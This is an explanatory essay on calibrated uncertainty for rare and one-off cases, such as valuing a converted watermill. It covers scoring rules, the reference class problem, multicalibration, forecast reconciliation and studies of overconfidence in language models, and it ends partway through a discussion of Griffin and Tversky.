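# Calibrated uncertainty in AI judgments about rare and one-off cases

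## What does calibrated uncertainty mean for a case that happens once?

Probabilities are calibrated when, over a set of cases, they match how often the claims they are attached to turn out true. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within weeks because they forecast rain repeatedly. People now ask AI systems for probabilities and price ranges where the record is short or missing, such as the value of an odd building, the chance of an accident that has happened once or never, or the likely end of a dispute without precedent. Each of these cases will have only one outcome. Statisticians and philosophers of probability have long asked what a stated 70 percent means in such a case, and on what grounds anyone could criticize it.

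Suppose that a model values a converted watermill at 800,000 euros. The same model has valued ten other mills that later sold. Four sold for less than the model's valuation, by 18, 9, 6 and 2 percent, and six sold for more, by 1, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 31 percent. On average, the prices were 3.9 percent above the valuations. If the new mill's price differs from its valuation by an amount within the same range, it will sell for between 656,000 and 1,048,000 euros. The 800,000-euro valuation alone doesn't show this range or the average error.

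### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Suppose the model had given a range of 10 percent either side of each of its ten valuations and called these 80 percent ranges. Such a range is a prediction interval, which is meant to contain the outcome of one new case with a stated probability. Six of the ten prices would have fallen inside, so coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true answer, would have been 60 percent. Ranges that miss more often than they should are one form of overconfidence, but ten sales are weak evidence of it. A method whose 80 percent ranges hold 80 percent of the time would still catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight. A range from −9 to +19 percent, or 728,000 to 952,000 euros for the new mill, would have caught eight. But that range was chosen after the errors were known, so catching eight of these ten prices doesn't guarantee an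 80 percent chance of catching the eleventh.

The usual test for plain probabilities groups cases with the same stated number. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of a model that forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain on several days; about 70 percent of those days should be rainy. A looser definition suits one-off cases better. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, requires only that the stated probabilities in a finite set add up to the number of events that occur. The cases can be unrelated, as long as they share a forecaster. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the mill selling above 800,000 euros, 0.2 to a painting reaching its reserve price and 0.1 to a flood. These probabilities sum to 1, so the model is calibrated on this set if exactly one of the three events happens.

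Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A system that answered "60 percent" whenever someone asked whether a mill would beat its valuation, without looking at the mill, would be calibrated as long as 60 percent of the mills it was asked about did so, but its answers would not help anyone choose between two mills. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) compares two weather forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. One always states 50 percent, and the other has a crystal ball and correctly states 0 or 100 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but the second is sharper. Sharpness is how narrow the stated ranges are, or how far the stated probabilities lie from the base rate. It depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) makes the standard recommendation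 that forecasters should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

The same paper contains a simulation that should worry the owner of a single mill. In each of 10,000 rounds, the outcome came from a bell curve with variance 1, around a centre that moved from round to round. An ideal forecaster knew the centre. A second ignored it and issued the same bell curve with variance 2 every time, which made its ranges about 41 percent wider. A third, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, gave each round at random to one of three assistants. One assistant set the centre half a unit too high, another set it half a unit too low, and the last overstated the variance. Gneiting and colleagues then ran the usual check, which looks at whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. All three forecasters passed, even though every forecast from the third was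 wrong, because its errors cancelled out across the rounds.

Dawid's remedy is to check subsets as well. If it rains exactly every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated overall but not on the odd days alone. But each subset contains fewer cases than the full set, and for converted watermills there are almost immediately too few to check.

### Scoring a forecast

A proper scoring rule puts calibration and sharpness into one number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one that comes from reporting what she believes. Two such rules dominate for yes-or-no events. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

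Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(the probability given to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better in both. (Gneiting and Raftery flip the signs so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses the opposite convention.) Suppose the model gives a 70 percent probability that the mill will sell for more than 800,000 euros. The table compares that forecast with the base rate and a much bolder forecast.

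| Stated probability | Brier, if it sells above | Brier, if not | Log, if it sells above | Log, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 70 percent | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99 percent | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and reports that number expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 99 percent instead worsens the expected Brier score to 0.29 and the expected log score even more, from 0.61 to 1.39. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and if even one event happens after being given a probability of zero, the average log score becomes infinite.

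In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. Forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. The actual forecasts got a lower (better) score of 0.19 because they distinguished occasions when rain was more likely from those when it was less likely.

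### Why one outcome settles so little

If the mill sells for 850,000 euros, the 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 and 0.36. These scores don't settle whether 70 percent was the right forecast, because 99 percent would have scored better, and one sale wouldn't show that 99 percent was right. The sale is still some evidence. It was 7/3 times as probable under a 70 percent forecast as under a 30 percent one, but only 7/6 times as probable as under a 60 percent one, so it barely favors 70 percent over 60. A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 100 percent.

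The calibration test doesn't work on a single judgment. On Höltgen's definition, the stated probability would have to equal the outcome, which is either 0 or 100 percent. A forecast of 70 percent would therefore fail whatever happened, while an unjustified forecast of 100 percent would pass if the event occurred. Calibration therefore has to be a property of a larger set of judgments. How large that set must be and which statistical tests to run on it are separate questions.

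Dawid lists cases where people plainly intend a probability for a single event, such as the climate panel's statement that human influence was "extremely likely" the dominant cause of warming, or President Obama's remark that the bin Laden raid had been "a 55/45 situation". Two works argue against the view that such probabilities are meaningless because only repeatable events have proper ones. *Objective Probability* (2013) points out that no particular coin toss can be repeated either; we can only make more tosses that we choose to class with it. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that the frequency view relies on a single-case probability. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads will almost certainly lie between 48 and 52 percent, but "almost certainly" is itself a probability for a single event, the whole run. Both arguments seem right. They show that a 70 percent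 probability for a single event can express a reasonable degree of expectation, but they don't provide a way to check it from that event alone.

Dawid himself holds that there is no true individual risk for a forecast to match. He would assess a prisoner's chance of violence by the odds at which he would bet, and would ask others to trust that number only as far as his other forecasts had survived testing. By the same reasoning, a 70 percent judgment about the mill is calibrated if it comes from a method whose judgments come true about as often as stated, across some set of cases that can reasonably include the mill. Höltgen argues that such a record gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust the next single forecast, and that someone who faces only a few grave decisions may sensibly be more risk-averse than the probabilities alone would suggest.

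### Scatter and ignorance

A price range for the mill can be wide because mill prices vary or because the model has little information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be evenly torn on both questions, but a dictionary would settle the second, and no comparable source would settle the first. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from variation that more data would not remove, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance that more data would remove.

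The ten sales let us roughly separate the scatter of individual errors from the uncertainty about their average. The errors have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and the standard error of their average is about 4.5 points. A thousand sales with the same scatter would reduce that standard error to about 0.45 points, but the typical error for one new mill, which combines both sources, would fall only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. By this calculation, nearly all the width comes from scatter, though the calculation leaves out the fact that ten sales are also a poor guide to how often very large errors occur.

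A probability alone does not show how much evidence supports it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, but on another occasion has too little data to be confident in her best estimate of 20 percent. The first estimate has more evidence behind it. This amount of evidence is called the weight of evidence, and it is distinct from the value of the estimate. The difference in weight may not matter if the forecaster must act at once, but it matters when she can wait, decline to answer or look for more information.

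The border between scatter and ignorance also depends on the model. Part of the 14 points is irreducible only for a model with no information about the state of the roof. If the model is given the surveyor's report, some of that scatter becomes predictable. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework, and adds that a richer model can turn some of it into structure.

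More data usually means more of the same kind of data, which may not help with a one-off case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes an example in which a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. All the training examples come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips unconnected with the bit. The question concerns a second place, where the label equals the bit. Even a million training examples give the learner no information about the bit, but a single observation from the second place reveals it. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: scatter, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. Mixed data help in proportion to the share that comes from the second place. If that share is one record in ten thousand, the learner needs roughly ten thousand records to make much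 progress.

### When old cases bear on a new one

Applying ten old errors to an eleventh sale requires an assumption about how they are connected. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. In Dawid's example of coin tosses, the sequence HHTTHTH must be exactly as probable as HTHHTHT or any other with four heads and three tails. A coin that wears with use and drifts towards heads would break this assumption. For the mills, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled all eleven errors and hid the dates, nobody could do better than guess at random which one belonged to the new sale. A rising market would break the assumption too, because recent errors would tend to be the high ones.

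Exchangeable cases need not be alike. Dawid imagines examination results for students of very different ability. An assessor who cannot tell the strong students from the weak ones may still treat their results as exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the assessor may then use the group's long-run failure rate, if it were known, as the probability for each student. Once the assessor learns that one student, Karl, is particularly bright, that rate no longer fits him. Similarly, if the new mill turns out to hold a licence to sell electricity and none of the ten earlier mills did, the errors for those ten may be a poor guide to its price. The assumption that makes past cases relevant to a new one therefore becomes harder to defend as the assessor learns more about the new case.

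### The unique asset, the rare event and the novel situation

Data can be scarce in a model's training, in the evidence it is given about the case, or in its calibration set, which is the set of cases with known outcomes used to determine how wide its ranges should be. Hard cases differ in which of these lacks data.

The watermill is a unique asset. A model may have trained on millions of property sales and may have a fifty-page file on this building, but few comparable mills have sold. There is therefore little evidence of what similar mills fetch, and the calibration set has only ten members. Dawid describes the same problem using a man named Sam and the risk that he dies within a year. Many people match Sam on age, sex and smoking, but the group shrinks as diet, exercise and other traits are added, until it contains only Sam. Deciding where to stop matching is known as the reference class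 problem.

Rare events occur in only a few of the many cases observed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a fatal crash of a self-driving car, the first after 130 million miles of testing. The training data and the calibration set both contain many uneventful miles and few crashes, however much the car's sensors record about the current journey. Average scores also do little to distinguish accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. If an event has a true rate of one in a thousand, stating that rate every time gives an average Brier score of 0.00100, and stating a rate ten times too high gives 0.00108.

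A situation is novel when the available cases come from a different process. Suppose that a new law strips mills of their water rights a month before the sale. The archive is as large as before, but the training data, sales evidence and calibration set contain no cases under the new rules, so exchangeability no longer holds. Höltgen connects this with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and takes it to be the absence of any prediction method that one trusts. A model's own uncertainty estimates are not a reliable way to detect this gap. Engineers often train several networks separately and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance, but Young proves that under some kinds of training this disagreement shrinks to zero even though the ignorance does not decrease. One sale under the new law could reduce that ignorance more than another thousand sales from before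 it.

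## Which earlier cases should count as comparable?

The converted watermill belongs to many reference classes. It is a mill, a listed building, a riverside home and a house sold in a certain county and year. Each class has its own base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred among its members. In 1866 John Venn wrote about the difficulty of choosing between such classes, and Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem.

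*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only 10 paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1 percent based on the whole crowd, 90 percent based on the scouts and 67 percent based on the Canadians. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but neither group contains the other, and their overlap contains only Alfred. Reichenbach saw no formal solution for cases like this and thought the assessor should find out more about the overlap.

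Roth and Tolbert do not mention that the counts in their puzzle answer the question. Only one person who paid was not a scout, so at least one of the two Canadians who paid was a scout, and that must be Alfred. The three percentages alone are not enough to work this out.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is which class gives an event its true probability. Hájek answers that events have probabilities only relative to some condition. For example, the probability that Alfred paid given that he is a scout can differ from the probability given that he is Canadian, without any conflict. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities to act on. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and holds that it affects every theory of probability informative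 enough to guide decisions. Höltgen adds that stating the condition does not determine the probability either, since two mortality tables can give the same 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis different chances of reaching 61.

### Few close comparables or many loose ones

An assessor can estimate how far a model's valuation of the mill is likely to be off by averaging the model's errors on comparable sales. That average can mislead for two reasons. The comparables may differ systematically from the mill, which produces a bias that more sales of the same kind won't reduce. Or there may be so few of them that chance moves the average around. Write b for the bias, σ for the spread of the individual errors and n for the number of comparables:

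expected squared error of the average = b² + σ²/n

The typical error is the square root of this sum. The table shows this error for four possible classes, using the spread of 14 percentage points found for the ten mills. The class sizes and biases are invented.

| Class | Comparables | Bias, in points | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills on the same river | 4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Converted mills | 10 | 2 | 4.9 |
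| Converted industrial buildings | 60 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Old houses | 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 |

The thousand old houses give a better estimate than the four neighbouring mills despite their bias, and would do so until that bias reached about 7 points. Increasing the spread among the houses from 14 points to 30 would raise their typical error only from 5.0 to 5.1. The best class here is one of the middle ones.

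For one sale, the choice between the four mills and the thousand houses matters less than the table suggests, because the mill's own price will also scatter by about 14 points around the right centre. Including that scatter, the typical error is 15.7 points using the mills and 14.9 using the houses. But if a lender had a hundred such mills on its books, the scatter would average out to 1.4 points, while a bias of 5 points would remain.

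Nobody knows the bias from using the houses, which the formula also requires. Suppose the errors for the four mills average 6 points higher than those for the thousand houses. The standard error of that difference is 7 points, so the true bias could easily be zero, which favours using the houses, or 12 points, which favours using the mills. The assessor doesn't have the additional mill sales that would settle the question, so he or she has to rely on knowledge of why mills might sell differently, or use a weighted average of the two classes, which is the idea behind shrinkage.

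People can also choose a comparison that suits them. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations of traits to match on, and a buyer and a seller could each probably find a defensible one that favors their side. Roth and Tolbert argue that using a machine-learning model does not remove the choice, because training a model amounts to finding the groupings automatically. Oliver Buchholz has argued that neural networks may avoid the problem in some cases, since they can learn from very detailed descriptions without overfitting. Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often give the same person different predictions. That seems a strong reply, because the networks should have converged on one correct grouping if the data had identified it.

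### Calibration on many groups at once

A modeller can require the forecasts to fit many overlapping classes at once instead of choosing one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement in 2018 and called it multicalibration. In Roth and Tolbert's version, the modeller lists the classes and sets a tolerance, ε. The model passes if, in every class on the list, its average forecast is within ε of the share of cases in which the event happened. The list can include classes defined by the forecasts themselves, such as all properties that the model gave a 70 percent chance of beating their valuation.

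The modeller corrects one class at a time. If the forecasts for listed buildings average 60 percent and the event happened for 70 percent of them, the modeller adds 10 points to every forecast for a listed building and then checks all the classes again. This may make the forecasts for riverside homes too high or too low on average, so that they need their own correction. The process must still end, because each correction lowers the model's average Brier score by the class's share of all cases times the square of the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency. If listed buildings are a tenth of all cases, this correction lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. The score starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so there can be at most a thousand corrections of that size.

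Adding classes to the list requires little extra data, since the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, but rare classes require a lot. Measuring a rate near 50 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 400 cases. If one property sale in 10,000 is a converted mill, a modeller would have to collect about 4 million sales to get 400 mills. With only ten mills, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. Conformal prediction faces the same shortage of cases when it sets ranges separately for each class.

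*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration to within a tolerance ε takes about 1/ε³ cases, against 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, leaving out constants and logarithms. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is 8,000 cases against 400. The larger requirement applies when the number of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks. If the list of groups is fixed, the rate stays at 1/ε², because one can divide the population into cells by group membership and use the average outcome in each cell. But twenty overlapping groups can produce more than a million cells.

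These rates use a measure of error that weights each group by its size, so a group containing 1 percent of cases can never contribute more than 0.01. At a tolerance of 0.05, a model could be as wrong as possible about every member of that group and still pass. Roth and Tolbert's definition doesn't weight groups by size, but it requires more data when a group is rare. Neither version gives the mill's owner much protection.

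### Making two models agree

Two models can fit every class on the list and still disagree about the mill. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to use such disagreements to correct the models. Take two models, A and B, that each forecast the chance that a property will beat its valuation. The user chooses how large a difference between forecasts counts as a disagreement, ε, and what share of cases with disagreements is acceptable, α. The procedure needs fresh data that neither model trained on, and runs as follows:

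1. Find all the cases on which A and B differ by more than ε. If their share is below α, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where A's forecast is higher and the cases where B's is higher.
3. In each group, compare the share of events that happened with A's average forecast and with B's. Pick the group and model for which the group's share of all cases, times the squared gap, is largest.
4. Shift that model's forecasts for that group by the gap, and go back to step 1.

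This works because if A's forecasts are all more than ε above B's in some group, their average forecasts also differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off by more than ε/2. Suppose A is higher on a tenth of all properties, with an average forecast of 70 percent against B's 50, and 52 percent of these properties beat their valuation. The correction lowers A's forecasts for the group by 18 points, which improves its Brier score by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. Every round improves one model's score by at least αε²/16, which limits the number of rounds. At the end, the models nearly agree on nearly all cases, and neither is less accurate than it was at the start.

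Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, wrote the first implementation of the procedure and ran it on five datasets often used to study fairness, including records of reoffending, income and German credit. They built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. The procedure converged quickly, and the models' predictions became almost identical. They also applied it repeatedly to larger sets of models. If one model in the set was accurate about a large enough minority group, the combined model kept that accuracy.

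Size matters because the method needs around 1/(α³ε²) cases, according to Roth and colleagues, ignoring logarithms and constants. This number does not depend on how complicated the models are or how much detail they have about each case. Using a tighter bound, Roth and Tolbert give an example in which both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.1 and must end up within 5 points of each other on 95 percent of cases. They calculate that this takes about 34,000 cases and 800 rounds, again ignoring constant factors. The 2023 theorem, which includes those factors, allows up to 25,600 rounds with the same settings, which a computer can still run quickly.

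Halving α multiplies the data requirement by eight under the 2023 bound. If converted mills make up one sale in 10,000, a disagreement confined to mills falls within the accepted share unless α is below 0.0001, and the procedure will stop without correcting it. Setting α that low, with ε at 0.05, would require on the order of 400 trillion sales. Even the average forecasts for a small class can stay far apart. With both tolerances at 0.05, the two models' averages can differ by at most 15 percentage points for a class containing half of all cases. For a class containing 5 percent of cases, the limit is 105 points, which has no effect because two average probabilities can't differ by more than 100.

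Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They describe a world where every day has a 50 percent chance of rain, and another where God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one could use a record of rainy days to tell the two worlds apart. If two models both gave a 50 percent chance of rain every day, the procedure would find no disagreement to reconcile, even in the second world, where each day's rain was settled in advance.

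They also discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Roth and colleagues can tell him nothing about his true probability, but they point out that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is better for the person. This is sensible, and a lender could treat a disputed mill the same way. But it only helps if the models disagree. Two models trained on the same thousands of ordinary houses may give the mill the same wrong number, and then nobody will send it to the panel.

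### Forecasts with a random element

Individual calibration would remove the need to choose a class. A price forecast is individually calibrated if each property's sale price has a 10 percent chance of falling below the forecast's 10th percentile, a 50 percent chance of falling below its median, and so on. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove that no test on a finite dataset can verify this for an ordinary forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same property. Its forecasts would have to match the exact distribution of prices for each property, and each property usually appears in the data only once.

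They get around this by making the forecast random. The forecaster draws a number between 0 and 1, say 0.2, and tries to issue a price distribution in which the eventual sale price sits at the 20th percentile. If the mill will sell for 850,000 euros and the forecaster uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50,000, it should centre the curve on about 892,000. If it draws 0.8 instead, it should centre the curve on about 808,000. Over many draws, the price lands at every percentile equally often, for this mill and every other property. One sale per property is enough to check the method, because the checker only compares the price's percentile with the number drawn.

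This makes forecasts less sharp, especially where outcomes are hard to predict. If the mill might sell for anything from 750,000 to 950,000 euros, the forecaster needs a curve that puts all of those prices near the 20th percentile. A curve with a standard deviation of a million euros would do this, with 750,000 at the 17th percentile and 950,000 at the 23rd, but no one could use such a forecast to set a price. Zhao and colleagues note that a forecaster can achieve individual calibration trivially without being useful, so they train for calibration and sharpness together. When they predicted crime rates in American communities, giving more weight to calibration produced better results for the worst-served fifth of the data but vaguer forecasts overall.

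They also simulated a bank whose customers could work out when it was overrating them. Random forecasts made these errors harder to exploit, and the bank did better with them than with ordinary forecasts. When customers applied at random, the bank did worse with random forecasts.

The drawback for the person judged is arbitrariness, since two owners of identical mills can get different forecasts, and one may lose a loan because of the draw. Averaging many draws would reduce the arbitrariness, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it destroys individual calibration. The guarantee therefore describes what happens across draws that the owner will never see, which makes it more useful to the bank than to the owner.

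### Is there a right class to find?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes the common view that if a risk score is calibrated among both black and white defendants, a given score "means the same thing" for a defendant of either race. Hu objects that every defendant also belongs to groups defined by age, sex, neighbourhood and much else, and the score will be miscalibrated in some of them. Calibration by race tells us how to interpret a particular defendant's score only if race is the right class for judging him, and people who rely on such calibration give no argument that race is the right class.

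Hu adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since one can always group together the cases that an imperfect predictor got wrong. If a model gives ten mills a 70 percent chance and seven beat their valuations, the other three form a group with a forecast of 70 percent and a success rate of zero. Multicalibration deals only with groups that one can identify in advance, and nobody could have picked out those three mills before the sales, which weakens this point. But Hu's main objection doesn't depend on groups found in hindsight, because the mill also belongs to identifiable groups that are too small to check.

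Höltgen takes the opposite view, that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so one should decide which sets matter and choose a method that should be calibrated on those. A set matters if the stakes are equal across its cases, because calibration there lets a decision-maker predict how often each gain or loss will occur. A lender with 200 similar loans on old buildings needs to know how many of those buildings will sell for less than the loan. If its model is too optimistic about mills and equally pessimistic about chapels, the predicted total will still be right. An insurer that covers only mills would need a method calibrated on mills.

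Höltgen applies this to Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on statistics for women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she could properly treat the number as her own risk, as long as she understood that another method could have given a different number.

Höltgen and Hájek largely agree on the metaphysical problem that there is no true reference class, and they seem to be right. But Höltgen's solution works best for someone with many decisions to make. The lender can choose a set of 200 loans and later count the results, while the owner sells only one mill. Höltgen himself says that calibration is too much to hope for on a set of only a few grave decisions, such as Jolie's choice of treatment. The owner still has to decide how far a record built on other people's buildings applies to the mill, and Hu objects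 that calibration on those buildings does not answer that question.

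## Do AI models become more overconfident when data is thin?

A language model will usually give an owner a price range even when the owner has no usable record of comparable sales. Researchers have tested answers like this when the model must estimate a figure that nobody has published, when its prompt contains only a few observations, and when it was trained on only a few examples.

A model could be overconfident about the mill because its confidence falls too slowly as its accuracy falls. Suppose it states 90 percent confidence on easy questions and is right on 90 percent of them, but states 75 percent confidence on hard questions and is right on only 50 percent. Thin data makes questions harder, so the model will be overconfident when data is thin, but it would be just as overconfident about questions that were equally hard for some other reason. Alternatively, thin data could cause overconfidence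 by itself. The model would then be more overconfident about mills than about ordinary houses even if it was right equally often about both. The studies strongly support the idea that confidence falls too slowly. The evidence that thin data adds to the overconfidence is weaker and comes mostly from small models.

### How confidence follows difficulty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) made questions harder without making data scarcer. Their test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for every guess, so the researchers could check each answer on its own. They registered their analysis plan in advance and put about 800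 of these questions to eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, and the true probability was 92.0 percent. Their confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82. If a straight line connects these two results, the models would be overconfident when the true probability is below about 66 percent and underconfident when it is above that. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

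Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise in models' stated confidence. In an extreme case, a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half the questions in a set and a 50 percent chance on the other half, but can't distinguish the two. Its best estimate is then 70 percent for every question. This makes it calibrated over the whole set, but 20 points overconfident on the hard half and 20 points underconfident on the easy half. Similarly, if a model could not recognise thin data on property, its ranges might be right across all buildings but much too narrow for mills.

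Each LifeEval question states how close the guess must be, so the difficulty is visible. The six chat models in the study still lowered their confidence only a little on harder questions. For each point that the best attainable probability fell, their overconfidence grew by 0.73 points on average. For Claude Haiku 3 the figure was 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better, with a figure of 0.17. Their average confidence of 53.5 percent almost matched the average true probability of 54.2 percent. But life tables are public, and the models may have trained on them. A model that has memorized the tables can work out how likely its guess is to be close, but nobody has published such a table for converted watermills.

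### Quantities nobody has tabulated

Models are heavily overconfident about figures they can't look up. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate pieced together from other facts, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, a contest for American school students. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave ranges for the answer's power of ten. Ranges that were meant to contain the answer 99 percent of the time did so 65 percent of the time on average.

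Asking for more certainty barely changed how many answers the ranges covered. GPT-4o-mini's 90 percent ranges covered 63 percent of the answers, its 95 percent ranges 59 percent and its 99 percent ranges 64 percent. Epstein and colleagues call their explanation a perception tunnel. They suppose that a model's information supports a certain spread of possible answers, but that the model bases each range on only a slice of that spread, at a random position. If the slice holds 65 percent of the probability, a 99 percent range covers 99 percent of the slice, or about 64 percent of the full spread, and a 90 percent range covers about 58 percent. In that case, asking for more certainty can't raise coverage above 65 percent, because the range never extends beyond the slice.

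These predictions come fairly close to GPT-4o-mini's results. But coverage would also stay flat if the model gave about the same range whatever level the user asked for. A further test gives some support to the idea that a model leaves out the tails when it states a range. Epstein and colleagues took the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to each power of ten as its next output, and built ranges from them. These ranges covered 85, 89 and 90 percent of the answers at the three levels. At least in this model, the output probabilities contained much of the spread that the stated ranges left out.

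*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven larger and newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data on personality, health and jobs, so the exact figures didn't appear in published sources. The models' 95 percent ranges contained the true figure only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did.

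Larger models did better. The ranges from Claude Opus 4.5 covered 42.6 percent of the answers, and those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 covered 9.5 percent. If the errors followed a bell curve, Opus's ranges would need to be about 3.5 times as wide to cover 95 percent of the answers, and Haiku's about 16 times as wide. Widening the mill's range by the Opus factor would take it from 10 percent either side of the valuation to 35 percent.

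Hobor and colleagues ran nine of the models at low, medium and high reasoning effort where the model allowed it. Higher effort produced wider ranges but didn't significantly change coverage or accuracy across all these models. Reasoning models did well on LifeEval, where reasoning can turn a remembered life table into a probability, but reasoning can't supply a survey result that the model never learned. Web search didn't reliably supply it either. In a small trial, search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140 percent and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77 percent. Conformal prediction, which widened the ranges according to the models' errors on other questions, did bring coverage close to 95 percent for most groups of questions.

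The wording of the questions may explain part of the shortfall. One sample question asks for a percentage with "a 95% confidence interval", which a statistician might take to mean the survey's sampling error. For a survey of 500 people and a result near 50 percent, that is about 4 points either way. A model that interpreted the question this way would leave out its own uncertainty about the survey result, which is larger.

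All the questions in these two studies concern figures that a model has to work out, so the results can't show whether the models would have done better on well-documented figures. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) allows a rough comparison, because it tests some of the same models on ordinary questions. It reports expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. The error was 14 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7 points for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, the gap between Opus 4.5's stated confidence of 95 percent and its actual coverage was 52 points. Some of the difference between 14 and 52 points may arise because stating a range is a different task from stating the probability that an answer is right.

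Accuracy also varied with the subject. Hobor and colleagues compared the models' estimates of percentages with a guess of 50 percent. The models beat that guess on 89 percent of the personality questions but only 61 percent of those from an American health survey. On the health questions, their median estimate was 18 percent, while the true median was 40 percent. Errors like these put the whole range in the wrong place, so widening it slightly would still leave out the true value.

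### Few observations in the prompt

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, or how clearly it points one way, from its weight, such as the size of the sample. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 percent of the time, but nobody knows which side. Three heads in three tosses point to heads more clearly than ten heads in seventeen tosses, but the sample is smaller. Both samples contain three more heads than tails, so both give a 77 percent probability that the coin favors heads (odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1). Griffin and Tversky found that people's confidence follows strength more than weight. People are therefore likely to be overconfident when a small sample points clearly one way, for example when the only three mills on record all sold above their valuations, and underconfident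 when a large sample leans slightly one way.

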